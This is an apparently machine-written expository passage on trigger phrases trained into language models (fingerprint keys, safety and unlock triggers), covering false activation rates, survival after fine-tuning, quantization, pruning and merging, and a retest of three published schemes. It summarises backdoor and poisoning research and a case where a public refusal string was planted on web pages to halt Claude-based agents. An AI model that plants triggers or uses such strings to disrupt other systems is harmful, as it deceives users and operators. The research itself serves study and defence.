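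The builder should decide what counts as success in the doubtful rows before running the test, because afterwards it is tempting to count any result as a success. In the third row, the right result depends on the kind of trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger within the prompt made little difference to backdoored models. That is desirable for a mode trigger but would be a fault for a key query.

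Conversations need separate tests because the trigger may appear in an earlier message or in one of the model's own replies. In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), an attacker asks harmless questions that lead the model to write the word "dormant", which then acts as the trigger. The researchers chose that word after counting how often candidate triggers occur in three public collections of chats. Such a count is easy to do and shows how often the exact trigger will turn up by accident, but not how the model will react to near copies.

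Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, test near copies of the trigger separately. Their near-trigger accuracy is the share of inputs containing a "similar-looking but distinct trigger" on which the model behaves normally. In one experiment, they trained a Llama model to comply with harmful requests followed by a trigger and to refuse an equal number of harmful requests without it. Near-trigger accuracy stayed high, although the training data, as they describe it, included no near copies. The two-word trigger of Zhang and colleagues did need near misses in its training data, so a builder can only find out by testing whether a particular trigger needs them.

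### English phrases at the end of a sentence

Li, Yi and colleagues tested short English keys under eight conditions. They used three editing methods, AlphaEdit, RLEdit and FPEdit, to put ten two-word phrases in capitals into each of three models. In six conditions, they inserted each phrase, in capitals or lower case, at the start, middle or end of 303 sentences from the Alpaca dataset. In the other two, they replaced one word of a phrase with a random word, as in "WHY IDENTIFIER". The table gives the share of these inputs that produced the fixed answer, averaged over the three models.

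| Test input | AlphaEdit | FPEdit | RLEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, end of sentence | 66.9% | 59.3% | 67.9% |
| Capitals, middle | 8.3% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Capitals, start | 8.4% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Capitals, one word replaced | 17.3% | 11.1% | 25.8% |
| Lower case, end of sentence | 6.2% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Lower case, middle | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Lower case, start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Lower case, one word replaced | 1.4% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

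AlphaEdit averages 13.6% over the eight conditions, but its rate is 66.9% for capitals at the end of a sentence and almost zero for lower case at the start. A builder should therefore report each condition separately.

The inserted phrases were the keys themselves, so the first row shows that the text in front of a key often made no difference. With AlphaEdit, that text seems to have helped. The three AlphaEdit models gave the fixed answer 67% of the time on average when the key came at the end of a longer text, but only 50% of the time when the key was the whole query.

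Part of the explanation may be that editing methods were designed to correct facts. ROME, an earlier method in the same family as AlphaEdit and FPEdit, tunes each edit with varied text in front of the phrase so that the correction works in any context. But RLEdit did just as badly, even though Li, Yi and colleagues had left out its usual rewordings. A more general reason is probably that the model starts its reply from the last position in the query, where a phrase at the end has the most direct influence.

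Changing the case helps because models usually divide "UNIQUE" and "unique" into different tokens. But programmers often use the term "unique identifier", so a rate of about 5% in lower case could still affect many people. The test sentences were also unnatural, because the program added the phrase after a complete sentence or inserted it into the middle of one. A programmer would ask "How do I create a unique identifier?" A builder should add real sentences that contain the phrase, which are easy to find for common words.

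### What zero means for mixed-language keys

The models that Li, Yi and colleagues edited with MCEdit gave no fixed answers in any of the eight conditions. These models had mixed-language keys such as 唯一 ИДЕНТИФИКАТОР, but their test inputs contained only the English phrases from which the researchers had made the keys. The other models received their actual keys inside longer sentences.

The result shows that English speakers are unlikely to set off such a key by writing about the same subject. None of the eight conditions covered what happens when the mixed phrase itself comes at the end of a sentence, or when one of its two words changes. MCEdit also makes the edit differently from the other methods, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the key from that of the method.

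A single word may not always be enough. Two of the ten Llama keys begin with the same Japanese word, モデル ("model"), and continue with the Russian word for "conference" or "licence". The model gave an accepted answer to both keys every time, so it must have used the second word to tell them apart. However, training pushed the model to use the second word for these two keys in a way that it did not for the other eight.

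Cui and colleagues used closer copies, the source sentences of their keys in all twelve languages, with no nouns replaced by foreign words. On average, 0.3% of the replies gave the fixed answer. Since there were 132 source sentences, a single sentence that produced the answer 40% of the time could account for the whole figure.

The rate fell to zero when they placed the text inside a longer question about the culture of the language's speakers. This wrapping also raised the activation rate for the real keys from 97.9% to 100%, so the extra context reduced both kinds of error. Neither group tested keys in which a different foreign noun replaces the right one, but a publisher could generate hundreds of them with the program that made the originals.

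### A trigger spread over two messages

A single trigger phrase can turn up by accident in almost any text. *CTCC* (Cross-Turn Contextual Correlation, 2025) instead uses a contradiction between two of the user's messages as the trigger. A user might write "I don't like drinking water" and then "I drank three bottles of water today". Neither sentence is unusual, but together they make the model give a fixed answer.

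The training set contains 2,000 conversations:

- In 500, the second message contradicts the first, and the model learns to give the fixed answer.
- Another 500 start with the same first messages but continue consistently, and the model learns to reply normally. These are the near misses.
- The other 1,000 are ordinary conversations about subjects such as customer support.

The researchers trained three models this way with LoRA and tested them on 95 contradictions, 47 of which were not in the training set. All three models gave the fixed answer to every contradiction and never gave it on 100 near misses and 100 ordinary conversations, half of them new. Their responses to the 47 new contradictions show that they had learned something like a rule. The publisher can therefore keep making new keys after a thief discovers old ones, but can't list all the conversations that will trigger the answer.

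Two other tests produced no false activations, one with 200 natural conversations and one with 5,000 samples from the Dolly dataset. The second is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because Dolly consists of single instructions, and unless the researchers joined them into conversations, none could contain a contradiction between two messages. *CTCC* reports false activation rates of 2.4% for Instructional Fingerprinting and up to 10% for Chain & Hash, but its version of Chain & Hash used ten training pairs, apparently without the near misses that Russinovich and Salem use to prevent false activations.

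The paper also argues that chance protects the trigger, because the contradiction has to fall on the right pair of messages. A conversation with i user messages contains i(i − 1)/2 pairs. If a contradiction is equally likely in each of them, the chance that it falls on the trained pair is:

p = 2 / (i × (i − 1))

With four messages, p is 1/6. With only two, it is 1, so the argument gives no protection in a short conversation. The argument also assumes that the model checks the position as well as the meaning, and that people contradict themselves no more often in their first two messages than later. Someone who writes "I'm vegetarian" and then asks how to use up leftover steak meets the condition immediately. Support services, where customers often correct what they have just said, would be a good source of harder test conversations.

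In a version with three messages, the first and third contradict each other. The near misses include conversations where the contradiction is between the first and second messages or the second and third, so the model also has to learn where the contradiction occurs. The researchers replaced the middle message of each test conversation five times, and the fixed answer still appeared every time.

### When the real key fails

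The same detector can be too narrow. To imitate a thief who tampers with incoming queries, *CTCC* deleted 5% or 10% of the characters at random and repeated each test ten times. Without deletions, all three schemes had activation rates of 90% to 100%. The table gives the rates after 5% and 10% deletion.

| Scheme | Llama 2 | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 95% / 75% | 95% / 86% | 88% / 93% |
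| Chain & Hash | 82% / 68% | 67% / 55% | 36% / 28% |
| CTCC | 91% / 80% | 89% / 81% | 82% / 77% |

Instructional Fingerprinting appears to improve on Llama 3 when more characters are missing. This is probably chance, so differences of about five points mean little. Chain & Hash is clearly more fragile on Mistral and Llama 3. Its key is just a single question. A CTCC contradiction is usually still understandable after losing a few letters, and the program can delete many characters from the dialogue around an Instructional Fingerprinting key without touching the key.

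Deleting one character in twenty would annoy paying customers, so a thief would probably prefer a milder change, such as converting every query to lower case, which most customers would hardly notice. At the end of a sentence, the English phrases that Li, Yi and colleagues tested triggered the answer about a tenth as often in lower case as in capitals. They did not test the lower-case phrase as a whole query, and a publisher with capitalised keys would need that test.

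A thief's service will usually also have its own system prompt, which the publisher can't see. To prepare for this, the publisher can send the exact key with no system prompt, then after a long one, one in another language, and one that demands a set layout. The publisher can also try a prompt that tells the model to open every reply with a greeting, because a test that checks only the first words can miss a fixed answer that comes right after it. If the activation rate drops under some of these prompts, the publisher can add similar ones to the training examples.

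### A thousand wrong answers in a million

Longer triggers tend to cause fewer false activations. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) measured this for triggers of one to five words, using 5,000 ordinary queries for each model and trigger length. The false activation rate was 0.8% to 1.2% with one word, 0.2% to 0.3% with two, and 0.1% with four or five. The activation rate also rose with length and exceeded 94% throughout.

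Even a false activation rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 wrong answers in a million queries. The 0.6% average that Li, Zhao and colleagues measured for their mode triggers would produce 6,000. The rates for separate keys also add up. If each of ten keys has a false activation rate of 0.01%, the model as a whole has a rate of about 0.1%.

The number of genuine triggers matters as well, because it may be tiny in comparison. Let q be the share of queries that contain the trigger, a the activation rate and f the false activation rate. The share of activations that are genuine is then:

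genuine share = a × q / (a × q + f × (1 − q))

Suppose a million users ask for restricted medical advice, and 100 of them give the password. With an activation rate of 98% and a false activation rate of 0.1%, the model unlocks its answers for 98 people with the password and about 1,000 without it. Both rates look excellent, but only about 9% of the unlocked answers go to people who should have them.

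The calculation is less damaging to an ownership claim because the publisher sends the key queries, so false activations among other users don't weaken the evidence. But those activations can expose the fingerprint. If hundreds of people receive the same unrelated word, someone is likely to post about it, and a thief can then block the word.

Small test sets can't rule out such rates. If the true rate is f, the chance of seeing no false activation in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for the rate:

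f ≈ 3 / n

After 200 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 wrong answers in a million. After 5,000 such tests, it could still be as high as 0.06%, or 600 in a million. To be equally confident that the rate is below one in a million, a builder would need to test three million ordinary queries without a failure. The builder could get that many by replaying logged traffic, if the service has kept it and its users have agreed to this use.

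Wrong answers may also cluster. An application often wraps every user's question in the same template, and if that template ends with something close to the trigger, the model may answer all of that application's requests wrongly. A test on a random sample of queries could easily miss this, so the templates of large customers are worth testing individually.

### Anthropic's test string

All these rates apply only when nobody is trying to set off the trigger. People who know the trigger can set it off deliberately, as they could with a public string that reliably stopped the AI company Anthropic's Claude models from responding.

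Anthropic's service uses classifiers to check each response for policy violations while sending it. When a classifier intervenes, the response ends, possibly mid-sentence, and the service reports a refusal as the reason without adding a message for the user. In 2025, Anthropic published a long test string in its documentation so that developers could check that their applications handled this correctly. Sending the string triggered such a refusal, so developers did not have to write a prohibited request.

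The service responded to the string wherever it appeared in the conversation, including in material that Claude had fetched. The blogger Aphyr put it on every page of a website to stop Claude from reading them. In Aphyr's tests, the string worked only when the page marked it as computer code. This may be because software that converts web pages into text often alters punctuation outside code, which would prevent an exact match. Claude also often read stored copies of pages, so Aphyr expected the change to take a few days to work.

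Other people used the string against Claude's users. In *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), clawtom, an AI agent built on Claude, describes how someone added the string to its Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Every scheduled session that fetched the page then stopped without an error message. The logs showed policy violations, which suggested that the agent was doing something forbidden, and it took twelve hours to find the cause.

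Removing the Wikipedia task didn't solve the problem, because the string was already in the stored history of earlier runs. Anthropic had warned in its documentation that refusals would continue until the developer removed the message that triggered them. The fix was to clear that history and replace the string in any fetched text before it reached the model. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that an attacker could also place the string in support tickets or shared documents, or use it to find out whether a product runs on Claude.

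The string belonged to Anthropic's service and isn't known to have been trained into Claude's weights. It produced the kind of refusal the service's classifiers return, which the documentation lists separately from those the model writes. Frichette likewise describes the problem as a risk in how applications handle untrusted text, not as a vulnerability in Claude.

Frichette reports that Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026, so the string no longer ends a response. The current version of Anthropic's documentation page, *Handle streaming refusals*, doesn't mention the string. Anthropic could withdraw it for all its customers because it ran the service. If a trigger trained into published weights became known in the same way, the publisher could train it out of future versions, but copies people had already downloaded would still respond to it.

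## Whether the pairing survives later changes to the model

Those copies may eventually stop giving the fixed answers, because people who download a model often change it. They train it on their own data, compress it to run on a smaller computer, or blend it with another model. Any of these changes can weaken a trained pairing, including one the publisher still needs.

### Why later training can erase a pair

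Fine-tuning changes the model's weights to lower the loss on the new examples. If none of them contains the key query, the loss is the same whether or not the model still gives the fixed answer. But the new answers depend on many of the same weights as the pairing, so training also shifts the wanted token's logit and doesn't correct the shift. With greedy decoding, the answer changes once a rival token's logit exceeds the wanted token's. If the wanted token has a probability of 60% and its rival 30%, the gap between their logits is only 0.7.

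Facts learned in pre-training are more durable than edited ones. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, edited false facts into GPT-2 XL (for example, that Apple developed Windows Mobile 6.5), then fine-tuned the model on unrelated data. Its recall of facts from pre-training stayed at about 80%, while it generally forgot more of the edited ones. A fact from pre-training has usually appeared in many texts and wordings, so it probably depends less on any one group of weights.

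*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (Cheng, Youssef and colleagues, 2025) compared how editing and fine-tuning change a model's activations. Fine-tuning caused larger changes across more layers, in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit. This suggests that fine-tuning overwhelms an edit with larger changes rather than reversing it. For instance, one model had been edited to say that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, it answered "London", not the original "Paris".

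AlphaEdit's changes were especially easy to erase. After 1,000 edits to Llama2, LoRA training on commonsense questions lowered the success rate from 93% to 50%. AlphaEdit works in directions that unrelated knowledge hardly uses, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that later training can overwrite these directions without penalty. This explanation is only partial, because in the earlier two-number example every unrelated query had a zero as its second number, so training on such queries would never move the weight that the edit changed. The edit is at risk only if the second number is small but not zero in the new examples, or if training changes other layers so that the key query reaches the edited layer in a different form.

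Training can erase edits even when it leaves the edited layers unchanged. When Cheng and colleagues trained only the layers that AlphaEdit had not changed, the success rate on Llama2 fell from nearly 100% to 60%. They also conclude that training some of the layers erases more edits than training all of them, but this is doubtful because their figure for training all the layers of Llama2, 90.55%, is identical to one they list elsewhere for GPT2-XL. Their other results for Llama2 under the same conditions are between 48% and 57%.

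Wen and Zhang could protect edits in an early layer by training only the last eight of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers. A publisher can do this when updating its own model, but can't make anyone else do it.

### How many pairs survive instruction tuning

Nasery and colleagues tested their Perinucleus pairs by fine-tuning the marked Llama-3.1-8B model on Alpaca for two passes over the data, then counting the keys for which the right token still ranked first. With both safeguards in place, more than 60% of 8,192 pairs survived, compared with the 77% of 1,024 mentioned earlier. Although a smaller share of the larger set survived, the number of surviving pairs rose from about 790 to more than 4,900.

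The share falls because the answers in a larger set have lower probabilities on average, so more pairs start close to being forgotten. Pairs whose answers were improbable from the start survive much less often. When Nasery and colleagues gave English keys random answers and used the same safeguards, only 9% of 1,024 pairs survived.

A publisher can partly predict which pairs will disappear with further training. The forgotten pairs tended to have lower probabilities in the marked model before that training, and measuring these probabilities before release takes one short run per key. How natural the key and answer were, as measured with the original model, made little difference.

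Publishers can also simulate later fine-tuning while they insert the pairs. The program repeatedly makes a temporary copy of the model, trains the copy briefly on unrelated text and checks how well it still gives the fixed answers. It then adjusts the real model to lower the loss of both versions on the pairs. For 1,024 pairs without the other safeguards, this raised survival from 97.1% to 99.3% but required extra computation.

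### Which training data does the damage

More training data erases more pairs, but with diminishing effect. Nasery and colleagues found that survival fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of Alpaca examples, so each doubling removed about the same share. The subject of the data also mattered, as MathInstruct, a set of mathematics problems about four times the size of Alpaca, erased fewer pairs than Alpaca did. The researchers suggest that mathematics problems interfere less with the keys because they resemble them less than Alpaca's general instructions do.

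Li, Yi and colleagues compared the same two datasets on models with ten edited pairs. They trained each model with LoRA for three passes over 6,000 examples, at the highest learning rate that kept training stable. Alpaca did more damage than MathInstruct in ten of the fifteen combinations of model and editing method. With the AlphaEdit version of MCEdit, for example, the activation rate on Llama fell from 100% to 56% after Alpaca and to 78% after MathInstruct. On Mistral it fell only to 90% after Alpaca, but Mistral was trained at a quarter of Llama's learning rate, so the figures can't show that it retains the pairs better.

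Mode triggers showed a different pattern in *Backdoor4Good*. Li, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their models on Dolly, a set of general instructions, and separately on code. Most triggers still worked after training on Dolly, but training on code weakened some of them, and refusal triggers were more sensitive in certain models. Training on general instructions may weaken the fixed answers to key queries because the instructions resemble those queries, but preserve mode triggers because it keeps exercising the same conversational behaviour. Nobody has tested this by putting both kinds of trigger through the same training.

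Li, Zhao and colleagues describe the triggered behaviour as fading rather than becoming erratic. But the activation rates they plot are for triggered inputs, so these rates can't show whether false activations increased. Fading can itself be dangerous if the trigger is meant to block harmful requests. The triggers were most durable when the new data left the system prompt alone, and weaker when it contained competing system instructions. An operator who fine-tunes such a model should therefore keep other material out of the trigger's place in the system prompt.

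### Storing the weights in fewer bits

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, which leaves fewer values to choose from. If the weights span a range R and the program divides it evenly, b bits give values this far apart:

step = R / (2ᵇ − 1)

For weights between −0.15 and 0.15, the gap between representable values is about 0.0012 with eight bits and 0.02 with four. If training moves a weight from 0.031 to 0.037, rounding to four bits turns both values into 0.03 and erases the change, while rounding to eight bits preserves most of it.

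*CACHE-UK* (2026), which covers editing compressed models, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) both explain failures after four-bit quantization in this way. But rounding can also enlarge a change. If the weight had moved from 0.036 to 0.042, its rounded value would have jumped from 0.03 to 0.05, more than three times as far. Over many weights, these losses and gains nearly cancel, leaving noise.

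*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* (2026) reports measurements on models that had picked up a preference from their training data. After four-bit quantization, more than 99% of the weight change from that training remained, measured along its original direction. Two quantization methods still had opposite effects on the preference, which the paper attributes to differences in how their rounding errors were arranged. A publisher therefore can't infer from one four-bit version how another will behave.

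### Deleting weights

Pruning sets the weights that seem least important to zero. A program that measures importance on ordinary text may delete weights that matter only for a key query. Li, Yi and colleagues tested both kinds of compression on their edited models. The table shows activation rates for Qwen, including the fine-tuning results. FPEdit is an editing method made for fingerprints.

| Method | Before | Alpaca | MathInstruct | 8-bit | 4-bit | 30% pruned | 40% pruned |
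|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 56.8% | 46.2% | 53.2% | 54.2% | 43.0% | 69.4% | 46.0% |
| FPEdit | 99.6% | 66.2% | 72.6% | 89.4% | 15.0% | 48.8% | 7.6% |
| MCEdit, AlphaEdit version | 100% | 80.0% | 90.2% | 95.6% | 59.0% | 79.8% | 49.8% |
| RLEdit | 99.0% | 74.7% | 69.8% | 94.8% | 78.8% | 89.8% | 73.0% |
| MCEdit, RLEdit version | 100% | 74.0% | 76.8% | 100% | 91.5% | 100% | 100% |

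On Qwen, FPEdit and the RLEdit version of MCEdit performed almost equally well before any change. After four-bit quantization, FPEdit's rate was 15.0% and MCEdit's was 91.5%. After the heavier pruning, the rates were 7.6% and 100%. Testing only the unmodified model would have missed this difference. Qwen is the extreme case, however. On Llama, FPEdit kept 82.8% after four-bit quantization and 74.6% after the heavier pruning.

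The AlphaEdit version of MCEdit lost about half its activations on Qwen after the heavier pruning, so the underlying editing method matters as much as MCEdit's additions. Plain AlphaEdit improved from 56.8% to 69.4% after the lighter pruning, so disturbing the weights can make a wanted token more likely as well as less likely.

### Why some edits last longer

Li, Yi and colleagues give two main reasons for the differences. The first is that AlphaEdit concentrates the fingerprint in few weights, where later changes can easily damage it, while RLEdit spreads it out. If spreading is the reason, it must happen within layers, because the number of layers changed doesn't explain the differences. On Mistral, the RLEdit methods changed only two layers, compared with five for AlphaEdit, yet the RLEdit pairs lasted better on Mistral than on the other two models.

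Spreading an edit across many weights makes the change to each one smaller, and four-bit rounding is most likely to disturb very small changes. A lasting edit therefore has to be both spread out and large enough to survive the rounding.

The second reason is the spare answers. If a change to the model suppresses one of them, a reply that gives another still counts. Li, Yi and colleagues also attribute FPEdit's results to its training objective, which pushes down every unwanted token in the vocabulary instead of concentrating on the strongest rival. Their test only weakly supports this explanation. Putting FPEdit's objective for unwanted tokens into MCEdit lowered the rate on the pruned Llama model from 90.0% to 87.8%, a much smaller drop than the collapse on Qwen, where they did not repeat the test.

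Larger sets of edited pairs were more fragile, and Nasery and colleagues found the same for fine-tuned pairs. On Llama, MCEdit's activation rate after 40% pruning was 90.0% with 10 pairs and 75.8% with 200. Before pruning, the two rates differed by only about three percentage points.

### Merging with another model

Merging combines the weights of two models of the same shape, often so that one model gains the abilities of both. The simplest method takes a weighted average:

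merged weight = λ × marked model's weight + (1 − λ) × other model's weight

If two models come from the same original and only one has the pair, averaging their weights equally halves the weight changes that installed it. As a rough guide, we can assume that the rise in the wanted token's logit also halves. In the mountain-packing example, training raised the logit of "Start" by 5.4, taking its probability from 4% to 90%. Half that rise gives 38%, which is still higher than "Pack", now at 27%. A random word that began at one in ten million needed a rise of 18.3, and half of that leaves it at about 0.1%. Answers that were already plausible should therefore survive merging much better than unlikely ones.

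Nasery and colleagues merged their marked model, which held 1,024 Perinucleus pairs, with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. With 90% of the weight on the marked model, 95% of the pairs survived. An equal merge kept 61%, and a merge with only 20% of the weight on the marked model kept 11%. They regard giving the marked model less than 50% of the weight as impractical because the merged model would lose quality. Whether it does depends on the other model, but a thief who already has a good unmarked model of the same family has less reason to steal the marked one.

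When an edited model is merged with another, the pairing's survival can drop suddenly as the other model's share grows. Li, Yi and colleagues merged their edited Qwen models with Qwen3Guard-8B, a model for detecting unsafe content. When they raised its weight from 0.2 to 0.4 times that of the edited model, the activation rate fell from 64.2% to 4.0% for FPEdit and from 92.4% to 11.0% for EditMark, another editing method. The AlphaEdit version of MCEdit fell only from 100% to 89.4%. The researchers suggest that its mixed-language keys are harder to overwrite, but its spare answers may also have helped.

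### Retesting and reinserting

A builder who changes a model should repeat the activation tests on the version that users will receive. A model offered in 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions needs three sets of tests. The tests should include ordinary queries and near misses, because a change that strengthens a weak pairing could also make it activate on more queries. If the trigger blocks harmful requests, the operator needs the results before putting the updated model into service.

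If the tests show that pairs have been lost, the builder can insert them again. Cheng and colleagues point out that edits may need to be redone after a model is fine-tuned, so inserting the pairs after the last round of training saves work. If a pair fails only in the four-bit version, the builder can strengthen it in the full-precision model, quantize again and retest.

The publisher cannot reinsert a pair into a stolen copy, so before release it has to fine-tune, compress and merge test copies and keep the pairs that survive. It should judge survival as strictly as it will in a dispute. Chen and colleagues report that most of their generated fingerprints survived quantization and fine-tuning, but their statistical test was lenient about wording. Such trials also cover only ordinary changes, and deliberate suppression is a harder test. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*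 (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks that evaded ten published schemes while keeping the models useful.

With spare pairs, a publisher can still recognise a stolen copy after some pairs are lost. Suppose each pair has a 77% chance of surviving, independently of the others. A publisher who has ten pairs and requires eight matches would fail to recognise a stolen copy about 41% of the time. With 100 pairs and a requirement of 60 matches, the publisher would almost never fail. If each answer was picked at random from three candidates, the earlier bound puts the chance of a false match below one in a million. Real losses are not fully independent, because one round of training can erase many similar pairs together. Varying the subjects and wording of the keys reduces that risk.

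## How three published schemes fared in an independent test

Researchers who propose a trigger usually test it themselves, on models and measures they choose. Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, instead retested three triggers that other people had proposed: a fingerprint, a safety prefix and an access key. They used Llama-2-7B or its chat version and tested each trigger for effectiveness, harmlessness, persistence, efficiency, robustness and reliability. Muhao Chen and Chaowei Xiao co-wrote all three original papers, and neither took part in the retest.

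### What the developers claimed

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* introduced this fingerprint and also proposed the six properties. The researchers trained four models to answer their keys, in the dialogue form, with the Japanese word for hedgehog. They then trained each model separately on three other datasets, producing 12 models. Every key still worked in 11 of these, and 75% of the keys worked in the twelfth. Inputs resembling the keys produced the answer at most 0.9% of the time in ten of the models, but 19.6% and 35.7% of the time in two Llama-2 models trained on Dolly. The researchers still considered the fingerprint robust because the random strings are hard to guess.

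Li and Kim use the name SafeTrigger for a scheme from Wang, Li and colleagues' *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024; conference version titled *BackdoorAlign*). The scheme is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune their models, since a customer's examples can undo a model's refusals. To simulate a bad case, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Harmful compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse, rose from 3.3% to 94.9%.

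The defence adds 11 harmful questions with refusals to the customer's training examples. The system prompt in each of the 11 starts with the same 150 random tokens. The customer's examples lack this prefix, so the model learns to refuse harmful questions when the prefix is present. The company then adds the prefix to every conversation without showing it to the customer. Harmful compliance fell to 3.6% with the prefix. The same model complied 26.2% of the time without it, and a model trained on the 11 refusals with no prefix complied 34.9% of the time. The defence was less effective on GPT-3.5-Turbo, where harmful compliance fell from 75.6% to 14.9%.

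Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, use a mode trigger to unlock knowledge. The model refuses questions on a restricted subject unless the system prompt contains a key of ten random tokens, and it answers all other questions normally. For each query x, the training data contain a preferred reply y_w and a rejected reply y_l. For a medical question with the key, the preferred reply is a doctor's answer and the rejected one is a refusal. Without the key, the two swap places. The loss is:

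L = −log σ(β × [log(P(y_w | x) / P₀(y_w | x)) − log(P(y_l | x) / P₀(y_l | x))])

P₀ is the probability before this training, β is a constant, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). When training starts, both inner logarithms are zero, so L is 0.69. If β is 0.1, making the preferred reply ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable lowers L to 0.49. This method, called direct preference optimisation, moves the model away from one kind of reply and towards another without requiring exact wording.

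Liu and colleagues tested one restriction on medicine, using about 7,320 questions from an online forum, and another on 20 of 200 invented authors, whose biographies they had first taught the model. Llama-2-7B correctly chose between answering and refusing 99.7% of the time for medicine and 96.1% for the invented authors. It also refused every restricted question when given wrong keys, which were ten random strings at each of three lengths. They concluded that only the exact key works, but a random string has almost nothing in common with the real key, so a key with one token changed would have been a harder test.

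### Effectiveness

The fingerprint and SafeTrigger worked about as well as their developers claimed. Li and Kim trained eight keys into Llama-2-7B, and all eight produced exactly the right word under greedy decoding. The keys also worked every time in Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. SafeTrigger cut harmful compliance from 94.9% to 5.5%, and from 94.7% to 6.9% on the newer Llama-3.1-8B.

SudoLM did worse, with an accuracy of 93.0% for its medical version and 67.4% for its author version. Most of its errors were wrong refusals. The medical version refused 9% of the queries it should have answered, and the author version refused 32%. The author version was less accurate than a model with no lock would be. A model that answered everything would score 90.9%, because only one query in eleven in Liu and colleagues' test calls for a refusal.

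Some of the gap may come from differences between the experiments. Li and Kim wrote their own version of the code because, they say, no official code was available, although Liu and colleagues' paper links to a code page. The two tests also used different unrestricted questions. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions unrelated to medicine, while Li and Kim took theirs from Alpaca, which includes requests such as tips for staying healthy. A model could reasonably mistake those for medical questions.

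Adding unrestricted training examples reduced wrongful refusals but also led the model to answer more queries it should have refused. When Li and Kim tripled the number of these examples, the share of legitimate queries that the model answered rose from 90.8% to 93.6%, while the share of its answers that went to legitimate queries fell from 99.9% to 97.9%.

### Harmlessness

Li and Kim compared each model with a baseline on ten benchmarks, without using the trigger. The table gives the change in percentage points on four of them and the average over all ten. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

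| Scheme | ARC-Easy | RTE | GSM8K | MMLU | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | +1.1 | +0.7 | +3.3 | +0.7 | +0.9 |
| SafeTrigger | −0.7 | −7.6 | −5.7 | −2.0 | −2.4 |
| SudoLM, medicine | −1.1 | +0.6 | +3.7 | −5.4 | +0.1 |
| SudoLM, authors | −12.2 | −0.1 | −7.4 | −3.7 | −3.6 |

The fingerprint caused no measurable loss in performance. The fingerprinted model's gain in mathematics probably comes from the ordinary instructions in its training set, since learning the fixed answer "hedgehog" can't improve arithmetic. The medical version of SudoLM, which also trained on ordinary instructions, gained about as much.

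SafeTrigger's loss on GSM8K is about 75 problems out of 1,319, which is too many to attribute to chance. However, the prefix may not be responsible, because the baseline appears to be the original chat model. If so, the comparison also includes the effect of the 100 harmful examples. In Wang and colleagues' own tests, those examples alone lowered a conversation score from 7.16 to 6.02 out of ten, and the model with the defence scored 6.25. Wang and colleagues claim that the defence does no harm, but they compare it with the model already damaged by those examples, so their claim is compatible with the losses Li and Kim found.

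SudoLM's results for the invented authors have a similar problem. When Liu and colleagues taught Llama-2-7B the biographies without a lock, its MMLU score fell by 3.5 points. Li and Kim measured a 3.7-point loss with both the biographies and the lock, so most of that loss may come from the biographies. There is no such comparison for the 12.2-point drop on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions.

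### Persistence and efficiency

All eight fingerprint keys still worked after further training on Alpaca, Dolly and GSM8K. They also worked after removing 20% of the model's weights and then training it on Alpaca. Keys failed only after heavier pruning. With 40% of the weights removed from both main types of layer, all eight worked at first and seven still worked after training on Alpaca. With half the weights removed, only one worked before the Alpaca training and none worked after it.

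SafeTrigger also appeared to last, but Li and Kim added the 11 safety examples to the new training data each time. Harmful compliance was 8.0% after training on Alpaca and 7.3% after Dolly, compared with 5.5% before. A company that runs its own fine-tuning service can add the examples too, so the test is realistic for that use, but it doesn't measure how long the trigger would last without them.

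The accuracy of SudoLM's medical lock fell from 93.0% to 71.5% after training on Alpaca, and to 86.0% after training on Dolly. The damage was greater than these figures suggest. In Li and Kim's data, half the queries are unrestricted, a quarter are medical with the key and a quarter are medical without it. The outcomes for every 400 queries can be calculated from this mixture and the rates they report.

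| | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 71.5% | 86.0% |
| Legitimate queries answered, out of 300 | 272 | 271 | 279 |
| Medical questions without the key refused, out of 100 | 100 | 15 | 65 |

After training on Alpaca, the model gave detailed answers to about 85% of the medical questions it should have refused. A model that ignored the key and answered everything would have scored 75%, so the lock had practically stopped working. Ordinary use would not have revealed the failure, because people with the key and people asking unrestricted questions still got answers about as often as before.

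The author lock's accuracy rose from 67.4% to 70.8% after training on Alpaca and to 78.9% after training on Dolly. It rose because the model had become more likely to answer in general and most of the test queries called for an answer, not because the lock worked better.

Anyone who updates a SudoLM model would therefore have to install the lock again, which takes thousands of medical questions, each with and without the key, and at least as many unrestricted ones. Li and Kim's fingerprint used 128 examples and took less than a minute to train. SafeTrigger needs 11 examples on top of the customer's own. Li and Kim say this is less than 1% of the training data, but it was about 10% in the main experiment, which used 100 harmful examples.

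### Robustness

The fingerprint was much less precise than its perfect activation rate suggested. Li and Kim tested it on six levels of input, each meant to resemble the real keys more closely than the last. A real key contains a request to decrypt a random string, a hint that the message is a fingerprint, and the beginning of the assistant's reply.

| Level | Input | Number of tests | False activation |
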